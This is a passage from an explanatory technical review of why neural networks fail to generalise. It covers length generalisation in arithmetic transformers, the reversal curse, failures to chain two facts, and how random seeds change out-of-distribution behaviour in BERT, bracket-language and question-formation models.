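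Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined labels and reversed digits with a position encoding called FIRE. FIRE applies a learned function to the ratio

log(c · distance + 1) / log(c · position + 1),

where c is a learned number. (For short inputs, a threshold replaces the position.) A token's distance from an earlier token is never greater than its position, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length. The function does not have to extrapolate to larger ratios on longer inputs. During training, the researchers also used randomly spaced position numbers from a range larger than the test would need. The best of ten models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit numbers.

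Another approach, *Position Coupling* (2024), gives the same position number to digits that belong together, such as the tens digits of both numbers and of the answer. Its models generalised much further from the same training lengths.

| Longest numbers in training | Generalises to: Zhou, Alon and colleagues | Generalises to: *Position Coupling* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
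| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

(The lengths for position coupling are those at which the median accuracy was above 95%.)

Like the sine and cosine inputs in the previous section, position coupling solves part of the problem in advance. It aligns the digits, so the model mainly has to learn how to add two digits and a carry. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined position coupling with a scratchpad, which allowed transformers to handle sums of several numbers, and multiplication, at about two to three times the training length.

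### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can run more steps on a longer input without more weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applied this approach to copying, parity and addition, varying the number of repetitions with the input, and found that it generalised to longer inputs better than the other methods it tested.

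In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied how far the advantage extends. Their models received a starting state and a list of operations to apply to it in order. They trained the models on inputs of up to 12 tokens and supervised only the final answer. Two kinds of looped transformer worked somewhat beyond that length. One kept the current state in a fixed place and moved its attention along the list, while the other passed the state from one position to the next.

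Replacing internal states with those from other inputs showed that the models used these states to compute later ones. Both mechanisms became unreliable on much longer inputs, because the internal signals degraded and the models rarely corrected their errors. On some tasks, the models also used shortcuts to reach the right answer without computing every intermediate state. Looping therefore provides the extra steps a long problem needs, but does not ensure that each step stays accurate.

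An architecture that differs more from the transformer may avoid this. Wei (2026) reports in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network trained to add 16-digit numbers went on to add million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Each position repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours using the same learned rule, and the states settle on discrete values, which keeps small errors from accumulating. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and the architecture suits addition unusually well because a carry passes from each digit to its neighbour.

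### Visual training data

Changing the training data can help even without adding longer inputs. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on descriptions of up to eight coloured shapes, each linked to an item. Given a colour, the model had to find the shape with that colour and then the item linked to that shape. Its accuracy was perfect on up to eight shapes but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

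The researchers then continued training with pictures of the shapes instead of written descriptions, and later mixed pictures and text. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%, although no training example had more than eight shapes. Tests of the model's internal states suggest that after training on text alone, it found the answer mostly by position in the list. Pictures have no such order, so training on them seems to have taught the model to match shapes by their identity, which it continued to do on text.

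Pictures also take up many tokens, so the model might have benefited simply from seeing higher position numbers. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the text. These tokens alone raised accuracy to 57.5%, less than pictures alone did, and using both raised it to 83.6%. The strategy a model learned also varied with the image encoder and the random starting weights.

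### Random seeds and model size

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models to add numbers, using the same data order but different starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of the training length, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. It also varied when only the data order changed. In-distribution accuracy therefore cannot identify which of these models will generalise. Stronger regularisation reduced the variation only slightly.

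Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 5 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums and outperformed one with 268 million. Jelassi and colleagues found that the larger model was worse with one relative encoding and better with the other. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

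Model size still has some effect. Very small models lack the capacity for long sums, and Jelassi and colleagues found that wider models extrapolated further in one series of experiments. But size alone does not predict success, and its effect depends on the encoding and the training lengths.

### Current language models

Most of these experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on one task, so they do not measure the abilities of the leading models of 2026. Testing length generalisation in those models is hard because their developers do not publish the lengths of the problems in the training data. A model that correctly adds two 50-digit numbers may have generalised from shorter sums or trained on sums of that length.

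Written-out reasoning and tools also change what the model has to do. Reasoning can replace one long calculation with many short steps, as the parity scratchpad does, but the model still has to find the right digits at each step. A model that uses a calculator no longer has to add, but it still has to copy the numbers correctly, and any number with more than ten digits contains repeated digits. Success with a tool is therefore evidence about the whole system, but not evidence that the model can do long addition by itself.

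Some evidence comes from released language models, though not frontier ones. Buzeta and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a text model with about 8 billion parameters, long lists of facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. It answered 62.6% correctly, and the related model Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also trained on images, answered 76.0%. On questions that required only one fact, the Qwen3 models with image training were about 98% accurate even when the list had 400 facts.

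### Which explanations fit

Architecture explains this failure well. Changing the position encoding or repeating the same layers can make a transformer succeed on a task it otherwise fails, and C-RASP predicts many of the results before training. But the format of the numbers and the variety of the training data also help determine whether a transformer learns to add.

Simplicity bias explains much of the pattern if simplicity is measured by the length of a program that a transformer can run. The low-degree measure fails on the task with 20 bits, so a general preference for simplicity is not enough to explain the pattern. An explanation based on program length is hard to separate from one based on architecture, because which programs are short depends on the architecture.

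The explanation that training data lacks coverage of longer inputs also makes correct predictions. Adding a few long multiplication problems to the training data fixed a failure that training on short ones had not, and longer training strings can help more than additional short ones. However, missing coverage does not explain why a transformer trained on short strings can copy longer strings when their symbols are all distinct but not when symbols repeat.

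A misleading correlation explains some cases. In the coloured-shapes task, position in the list reliably predicted the answer in training but not on longer lists, and training on pictures made the model rely less on position. Such a correlation does not explain the failure on parity, where the difficulty is computing the answer at all.

The random seed matters most when a transformer can learn the right algorithm but could also fit the training data without it. In addition with labels and FIRE, for example, models trained from different seeds agree on short sums but disagree on long ones. Without such help, transformers trained on parity did no better than guessing on longer strings, so changing the seed does not replace a scratchpad.

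## Language models that cannot reverse or chain the facts they have learned

Language models can also fail on short, ordinary questions. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Reversal Curse* that such errors reflect a general failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn to answer with A when asked about B.

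### Invented celebrities and real ones

To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues made up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings. The next table shows how often the largest model answered new questions correctly.

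| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match. That is harder to achieve for a description than for a name.)

A model could answer wrongly and still have learned something about the reverse direction, so the researchers compared the probability it assigned to the correct name with the probability it assigned to a random one. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs on models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

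The training data also included 30 other facts stated in both orders, from which a model might have learned that such statements can be reversed. Including these facts didn't help, and neither did changing the fine-tuning settings, using a different family of models or making the dataset more than ten times as large.

GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when it was only stored in their weights. Given a statement and three worked examples of reversal, models of every size reversed the statement with at least 96% accuracy, and nearly always 100%.

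Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. This evidence is less conclusive because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and the model may have avoided discussing private individuals. But Llama-1 models that had not been trained to respond to users were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

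A likely reason is that far more texts mention Tom Cruise's mother than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that even trillions of words of training text don't solve the problem, because most names and facts are rare.

Not every statement can be reversed by swapping its two ends. For example, "John is tall" would become "tall is John", which is not a sensible sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task with an inverse relation, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of". A model that treated all statements as symmetric would make other errors.

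### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, derive the failure from the way gradient descent changes the weights. In the simplest case, the model is just a table W, where W[a,b] is the score of token b as the continuation of token a. The probability of b after a is

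p(b | a) = exp(W[a,b]) / Σᵥ exp(W[a,v]),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. If the training text is "a b", the loss is −ln p(b | a), and one step of gradient descent has two effects:

- W[a,b] rises by η · (1 − p(b | a)).
- W[a,v] falls by η · p(v | a) for every other token v.

The loss contains only scores from row a, so training changes no other row. W[b,a], the score needed to answer the reverse question, is in row b, so it keeps its starting value.

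Suppose there are 100 tokens and all scores start at 0, so every probability is 1%. When training has raised W[a,b] to 10, the other scores in row a have fallen to about −0.1 and p(b | a) is 99.6%, but p(a | b) is still 1%. The table could also store the reverse fact, but the loss does not depend on W[b,a]. Training on other pairs in both orders does not help, because it changes only the rows for those pairs.

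Real language models represent tokens as vectors that share weights, so training on one pair of tokens can affect another. Zhu and colleagues also studied a model in which the score of y after x is x · Θy, where x and y are fixed random vectors and Θ is a matrix of weights. Ignoring small corrections for the other tokens, a training step on "x y" raises the score of y after x in proportion to |x|² · |y|², which is about 1, and the score of x after y in proportion to (x · y)². For random vectors with 1,000 entries, (x · y)² averages 1/1,000. They prove that, with enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed pairs stays high.

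Their theorem for one-layer transformers concerns three-token sequences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The model trains on many pairs in both directions and on some in only one. For the pairs seen in one direction, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that direction, but in the other it never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of M tokens.

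The proof simplifies the transformer so much that its answer depends only on the first token, and the arrow has no effect. No training could teach such a model that one arrow reverses the other. An experiment with a 24-layer transformer therefore provides important additional evidence. The transformer was trained on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten random seeds, its answers in the missing direction were no better than guesses, and the corresponding scores stayed close to zero.

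*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reaches a similar result by analysing the max-margin solution, which also explained why image classifiers use backgrounds. When the training data contain only forward facts, this solution sets the weights that would store the reverse facts to zero.

### Fixes and a rival explanation

If this account is right, a model should learn to answer with A only if training makes it predict A from B. Golovneva and colleagues made models do this by training them on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed except within names and other chosen phrases. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

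Another option is to change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. Fine-tuning Llama with a method called BICO raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, also suffer less from the reversal curse.

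A model may get better at answering reversed questions without storing one fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of training with masked words on four reversal benchmarks. Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Tests of internal representations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, much like W[a,b] and W[b,a] in the table.

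Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect instead that the reversal curse arises because transformers fail to bind information into stable concepts. They argue that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle different concepts. They report that a design based on JEPA, an architecture that predicts internal representations, overcomes the curse without reversed training text or attention to later words, and that adding memory layers that keep concepts apart improves the results further.

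Wang and Sun's result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' derivation. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the reverse score hardly changes because an entity's role as input and its role as output are almost unrelated in the weights. A network that represents each entity consistently might connect the two roles. But Wang and Sun's result suggests that a suitable architecture can learn to reverse facts without seeing them in reverse, which limits the derivation's scope.

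### Chaining two facts

Language models can also fail at questions that require two stored facts. A model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet fail to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The model has to first identify Michelle, who is called the bridge entity, and then look up her birth year.

The simplest failure to chain facts also follows from the table. Training on "a b" and "b c" raises W[a,b] and W[b,c], but not W[a,c]. Zhu and colleagues prove for their one-layer transformer that the probability of answering directly with c stays at or below 1/M, even when the model has learned both facts almost perfectly. If the model can write b first, it can then continue to c. This is a simple case of chain-of-thought reasoning, which works like the scratchpad for parity.

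A transformer with several layers could in principle do both steps internally. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one can learn to. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, each linking one entity to another by one of 200 relations. The transformer trained on all of these facts, but the two-step facts in its training data used only 95% of them. The ID test used new two-step facts built from that 95%. The OOD test combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the model had learned individually but never used in a chain.

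After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training data, but its ID accuracy had not exceeded 9.2%. The researchers continued training for about 50 times as long, and ID accuracy rose to almost 100%. Such a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking. OOD accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. More data and larger models did not change this.

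Comparing facts produced a different result. The model learned attributes such as age for 1,000 entities and had to say whether one entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than another's. It again trained on all the individual facts, but the training comparisons used only 90% of them. After long training, it could also compare entities using the other 10%.

### Where the facts are stored

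Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the eight-layer model stores its facts. They replaced internal states with states from other inputs to find which states affected the answer, and decoded the states into the tokens they most resembled. In the chaining task, the lower layers found the bridge entity, which was present in the internal state by layer 5, and the upper layers used it to find the answer.

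The second step can use only facts stored in the upper layers, so a fact used in both steps must be stored twice. Training favours a second copy only for facts that appear as the second step of a training example. The OOD facts never appear there, so the model stores them only in the lower layers. On OOD questions, the model still found the bridge entity but could not complete the second step.

To compare two ages, the model looks up both at the same time in its lower layers, and the upper layers only compare them. The model therefore doesn't need a second copy of the facts, and comparison works the same way for out-of-distribution facts as for in-distribution ones.

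The same account suggests why grokking happens. In the main experiment, a model that memorises every answer has to store 313,600 facts: the 40,000 individual facts and 273,600 two-step facts. If it chains facts instead, it needs at most two copies of each individual fact, or 80,000. Wang and colleagues argue that training slowly moves towards the solution that requires less storage. As this predicts, grokking was faster when the training data contained more two-step facts per individual fact, and when weight decay was stronger.

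But this tendency to store less does not help on the OOD test, because extra copies of the OOD facts in the upper layers would take up space without improving any answer in training.

### Using the same layers twice

If the lower and upper layers share weights, a fact stored once is available for both steps. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The model then learned to chain out-of-distribution facts, though much more slowly than in-distribution ones.

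Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using looped transformers, which the previous section discussed for longer inputs. Their model applied a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, which makes it an ordinary transformer, the model failed completely on the out-of-distribution test. With two passes it succeeded after about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data), and with four passes after about 2,000.

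An ordinary eight-layer transformer uses as much computation as four layers applied twice, but its OOD accuracy stayed at zero however long it trained, so the number of layers alone does not explain the looped model's success. The looped model first memorised its training data, then learned to chain ID facts, and only much later chained OOD ones. At that last stage, its internal states showed the bridge entity followed by the right answer. The ordinary model also found the bridge entity but failed on the second step.

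Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains by training models on up to 12 steps and then running them with more passes than in training. A model trained with six passes could then handle chains of up to 14 steps, and one trained with eight could handle up to 19. Without the extra passes, the models had trouble going beyond the training lengths. But too many passes made the answers worse, especially for the longest chains, because the right answer there had only a small lead over the alternatives.

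### Recent large models

Tests of how well large language models chain real facts are hard to interpret, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without chaining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many texts mention her together with the United States, so a model might correctly answer "the United States" without knowing the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

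*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This would fit Wang and colleagues' account if pretraining had stored the real facts in more than one place, but the result does not show that it did.

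Newer models do better on real facts. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* tested models on a new set of questions that they had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. These scores show that the models can sometimes chain facts, but still far from reliably.

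Putting the facts in the prompt solves the reversal problem but does not always solve the chaining one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining two of these facts. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the test does not involve facts stored in the weights.

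It is less clear whether the leading models still have the reversal curse, because no reversal tests of the 2026 models seem to have been published. As with long sums, a correct answer would be weak evidence that a model can reverse facts, because it may have trained on the reversed fact. A fair test would need facts that the model had certainly seen in only one direction.

### Which explanations fit

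Missing training coverage explains the reversal curse well, but only if we count coverage separately for each fact and direction. Training on "B is A" fixes the failure for that fact, but training on many other facts in both orders does not. Coverage explains less about the two-step tasks of comparing facts and chaining them. In both tasks, the out-of-distribution facts appeared in training individually but never in combination. The model could still compare these facts, but it could not chain them.

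Architecture best explains the failure to chain facts, because sharing weights between layers fixes it without any change to the training data. Wang and colleagues' account of where facts are stored also predicts this fix, whereas UK AISI criticises many other explanations for only describing failures after the fact.

The table and the transformer can both represent a fact in each direction, but gradient descent on next-word prediction does not change the weights for the untrained direction. Architecture alone therefore does not explain the reversal curse, and changing the training objective can help. Changing the architecture can also help, if Wang and Sun's results hold up.

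Simplicity bias contributes to both failures. The max-margin solution has zeros where the reverse facts would be, and a model biased towards using less storage does not keep second copies of facts that it did not need to chain in training. In the chaining task, however, the simplest solution would store each fact once and use it for both steps, which an ordinary transformer cannot do because its layers do not share weights. What counts as simple therefore again depends on the architecture.

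A misleading correlation does not explain either failure. Berglund and colleagues' training data contained as many facts with the name first as with the description first, so the models could not have learned from it to expect names first. The links between entities in the chaining task were random. Correlations in real text are more likely to hide the failure than to cause it, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson.

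Chance explains little of this failure, because models failed the reversal experiments with every random seed. In Berglund and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on reversed questions differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between seeds and was always practically zero.

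## Training runs that agree in testing and disagree on new data

The random seed made almost no difference to the reversal curse, but in other tasks it strongly affects how a network handles out-of-distribution data, even when all runs score almost the same on in-distribution tests.

### A hundred runs of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT. They differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

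Each of the 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All the runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The OOD test was HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to reveal shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. Every run scored at least 93% on pairs where this shortcut gives the right answer, but scores ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. The next table breaks down the second group of pairs by type.

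| First sentence | What it does not imply | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
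| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every run failed on the last type, and even the best runs were only moderately better than guessing on the others. The seed affected how much a model relied on the shortcut, but no seed produced a model that handled these sentences reliably.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change can improve) and that each run ends up in one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that did relatively well on these pairs lie in a different basin of the loss from the runs that failed. This supports the idea of several minima, but it does not explain why a run enters one basin rather than the other.

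D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training set-up is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well on ID tests but behave differently on other data. The sixteen rules that fit the red pixel data show that such networks are possible, and the BERT runs show that ordinary training can produce them.

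### Two rules for brackets

MultiNLI is too varied for anyone to list the rules that fit it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, therefore trained transformers on a simpler task, in which they had to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
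- **Nesting:** accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The training data contained no strings of this last kind, and the OOD test contained only such strings. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that follows the counting rule accepts them all and scores 0%.

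The researchers trained 270 small transformers, 15 for each of 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) and weight decay. Each group of 15 used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every model reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy, but on the out-of-distribution strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%.

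Another 18 models scored about 55% because they accepted any OOD string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on ID data, where it accepts half of the strings that a model should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that these models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on ID data.

In some settings, the seed hardly mattered. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count, and every two-layer model trained with the strongest weight decay learned nesting. Three-layer models varied much more. Li and colleagues compared models that differed only in their starting weights or only in their data order. OOD accuracy often differed by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Starting weights and data order had similar effects.

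### How the training data affect the role of chance

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the training data influence both which rule a model learns and how much that rule varies with the random seed. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model must move "does" to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule correctly moves "does". The out-of-distribution test used only sentences like this one, so the linear rule scores 0% and the hierarchical rule 100%.

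In this sentence, the clause "who doesn't sing" comes between the subject and its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. Such sentences would reveal the right rule if they appeared among the training questions, but they could appear in a second training task, in which the model only had to copy statements.

The researchers trained models with 50 random seeds on each version of the data, and every model was 100% accurate on in-distribution questions. When the copying task contained no centre-embedded sentences, all 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When it contained only centre-embedded sentences, the models strongly favoured that rule, although they never saw a question formed from such a sentence. Qin and colleagues suggest that centre embedding makes it inefficient to predict a verb from the words just before it, so the model learns to track the sentence's structure.

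Chance had more influence when the copying task mixed centre-embedded sentences with ones whose extra clause came at the end. The runs that settled down all finished at either 0% or 100% OOD accuracy. With some mixtures, different seeds led to opposite results. Other runs never settled. The researchers measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 training steps and defined a run's instability as the average change from one measurement to the next:

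instability = (1/T) · [|A₁ − A₀| + … + |A_T − A_(T−1)|],

where A₀ to A_T are the successive accuracies. A run that stays at 100% has an instability of 0, and one that keeps jumping between 20% and 80% has an instability of 60 percentage points. The OOD accuracy of such a run also depends on when training stops, although its ID accuracy stays steady throughout.

Data diversity also mattered. Qin and colleagues varied the number of grammatical structures among the centre-embedded sentences while keeping the number of sentences the same.

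| Different structures | Result across 50 seeds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the rule works only for sentence structures seen in training |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied sentences had their extra clause at the end, but the models trained on the most diverse data then learned the linear rule. More diverse data made the models learn a general rule, but sometimes the wrong one. These experiments used an artificial language with a vocabulary of only 72 tokens, so the thresholds may not apply to ordinary text.

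Other architectures can be just as sensitive to the seed. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), a type of recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, got the first word of its output right in 17% to 90% of out-of-distribution cases, depending on the seed.

But language models do not always learn grammar so unpredictably. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. The best and worst seeds' scores typically differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in about one combination in ten they differed by more than 0.16. However, three seeds can easily miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in five fails, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.8³, or 51%.

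### Predicting the rule from a model's attention

ID accuracy does not reveal which rule a model has learned, so Li and colleagues tried to infer the rule from the model's attention on ID data. A position in a bracket string is a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets up to and including that position, as at the third bracket of "())(". Some attention heads consistently separated violations from other positions, either by giving every violation more attention than every other position or by giving every violation less.

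The researchers looked for these heads in the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models that had one, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

The researchers then tested how well the attention heads predicted the rule in models held out from the analysis. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the models. Predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85. Predictions from depth, number of heads and weight decay alone scored 0.95, but only for familiar settings. When the researchers held out all the models with one combination of depth and weight decay, the score for these predictions fell to 0.54, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the attention heads.

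A second experiment isolates the effect of the seed more clearly. It used 79 transformers that were trained to form questions, as in Qin and colleagues' experiments, and that differed essentially only in their random seeds. Some had an early attention head that focused on the auxiliary of the main clause, and this predicted hierarchical behaviour with a score of 0.76. ID data can therefore reveal some, but not all, of the seed's effect on a model's behaviour.

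An attention pattern can be a useful sign of the nesting rule without helping to carry it out, and can even interfere with it. Li and colleagues tested whether the heads that track violations carry out the rule by making the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. Models whose heads had always favoured violations then did worse on OOD strings, but models whose heads had switched their preference depending on how the string ended did better. In the question task, disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

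Making attention uniform lowered the bracket models' ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often changed their OOD accuracy considerably. A researcher who disables part of a network and tests the network only on ID data could therefore wrongly conclude that the part does not matter.

### When only the order of the data differs

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles had a median accuracy above 95% on each of three other kinds of object (handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographed objects), but one of its five runs did much worse on all three. A CLIP ResNet fine-tuned on handwritten characters also generalised well in three of its five runs, but the other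 two did substantially worse on all three kinds of object that were new to it.

Each run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the grouping of images into batches was left to chance, so Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to that grouping. These two set-ups generalised best overall, and no others showed such a clear split on all three kinds of object. Five runs are enough to show that batching can make this difference, but too few to estimate how often it does.

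### Why differences on ID tests are mostly noise

Small differences in ID test accuracy between seeds can also be misleading. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so they had done well on particular test images by chance and were not better networks overall.

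This happens because a network's errors on different images are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the errors were independent, 0.362 · 0.607 = 22.0% of the runs would get both images right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. With fully independent errors on n images, the variance of test accuracy is

(1/n²) · [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)],

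where εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with a measured 0.149. Variances add, so the difference in true accuracy between runs has a standard deviation of only about √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

Jordan's result is compatible with large OOD differences between runs. Jordan proves that the variance of the true error rate equals the average covariance between the errors on two random inputs, so it is small when errors are independent and large when they tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose a test has 10,000 inputs and each run has a 50% chance of getting any given input wrong. If the errors are independent, test accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. But if half of the runs follow a rule that is wrong on every input and the rest follow one that is always right, the standard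 deviation is 50 points, however large the test is. These runs can still have equal ID accuracy if the two rules agree on ID data.

The BERT results cannot be noise of this kind. On the sentences with subject and object swapped, accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors could cause that much variation only in a test with eight or fewer sentence pairs, and HANS has far more.

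Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNets on ImageNet with different seeds. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches, which is over seven times as large but still small. Jordan does not know why accuracy varied more on sketches. Some seeds may make networks rely more on features that sketches lack, but the experiment did not test this.

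Seeds can also make a real difference to in-distribution accuracy when training is unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.21 points for the smaller model, the size that McCoy and colleagues used, and 2.08 points for the larger one.

### Which explanations fit

Chance explains these differences well, because the BERT, bracket and question models agreed on in-distribution tests and disagreed on out-of-distribution ones. The training data and architecture together do not determine how these models generalise, and the same is true of the transformers that agreed on short sums but disagreed on long ones.

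The data and the architecture limit what chance can change. No one-layer transformer learned the nesting rule with any seed. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, all scored above 60% on the OOD bracket strings, so none of them had learned to count. Architecture therefore explains which rules a network can learn, but which of those rules a particular run learns depends on chance.

A misleading correlation can explain why the BERT models did badly on average, since word overlap between two sentences is a plausible but unreliable sign that one follows from the other. But all the runs trained on the same examples, so the correlation does not explain why one run scored 0% and another 66% on the same test sentences.

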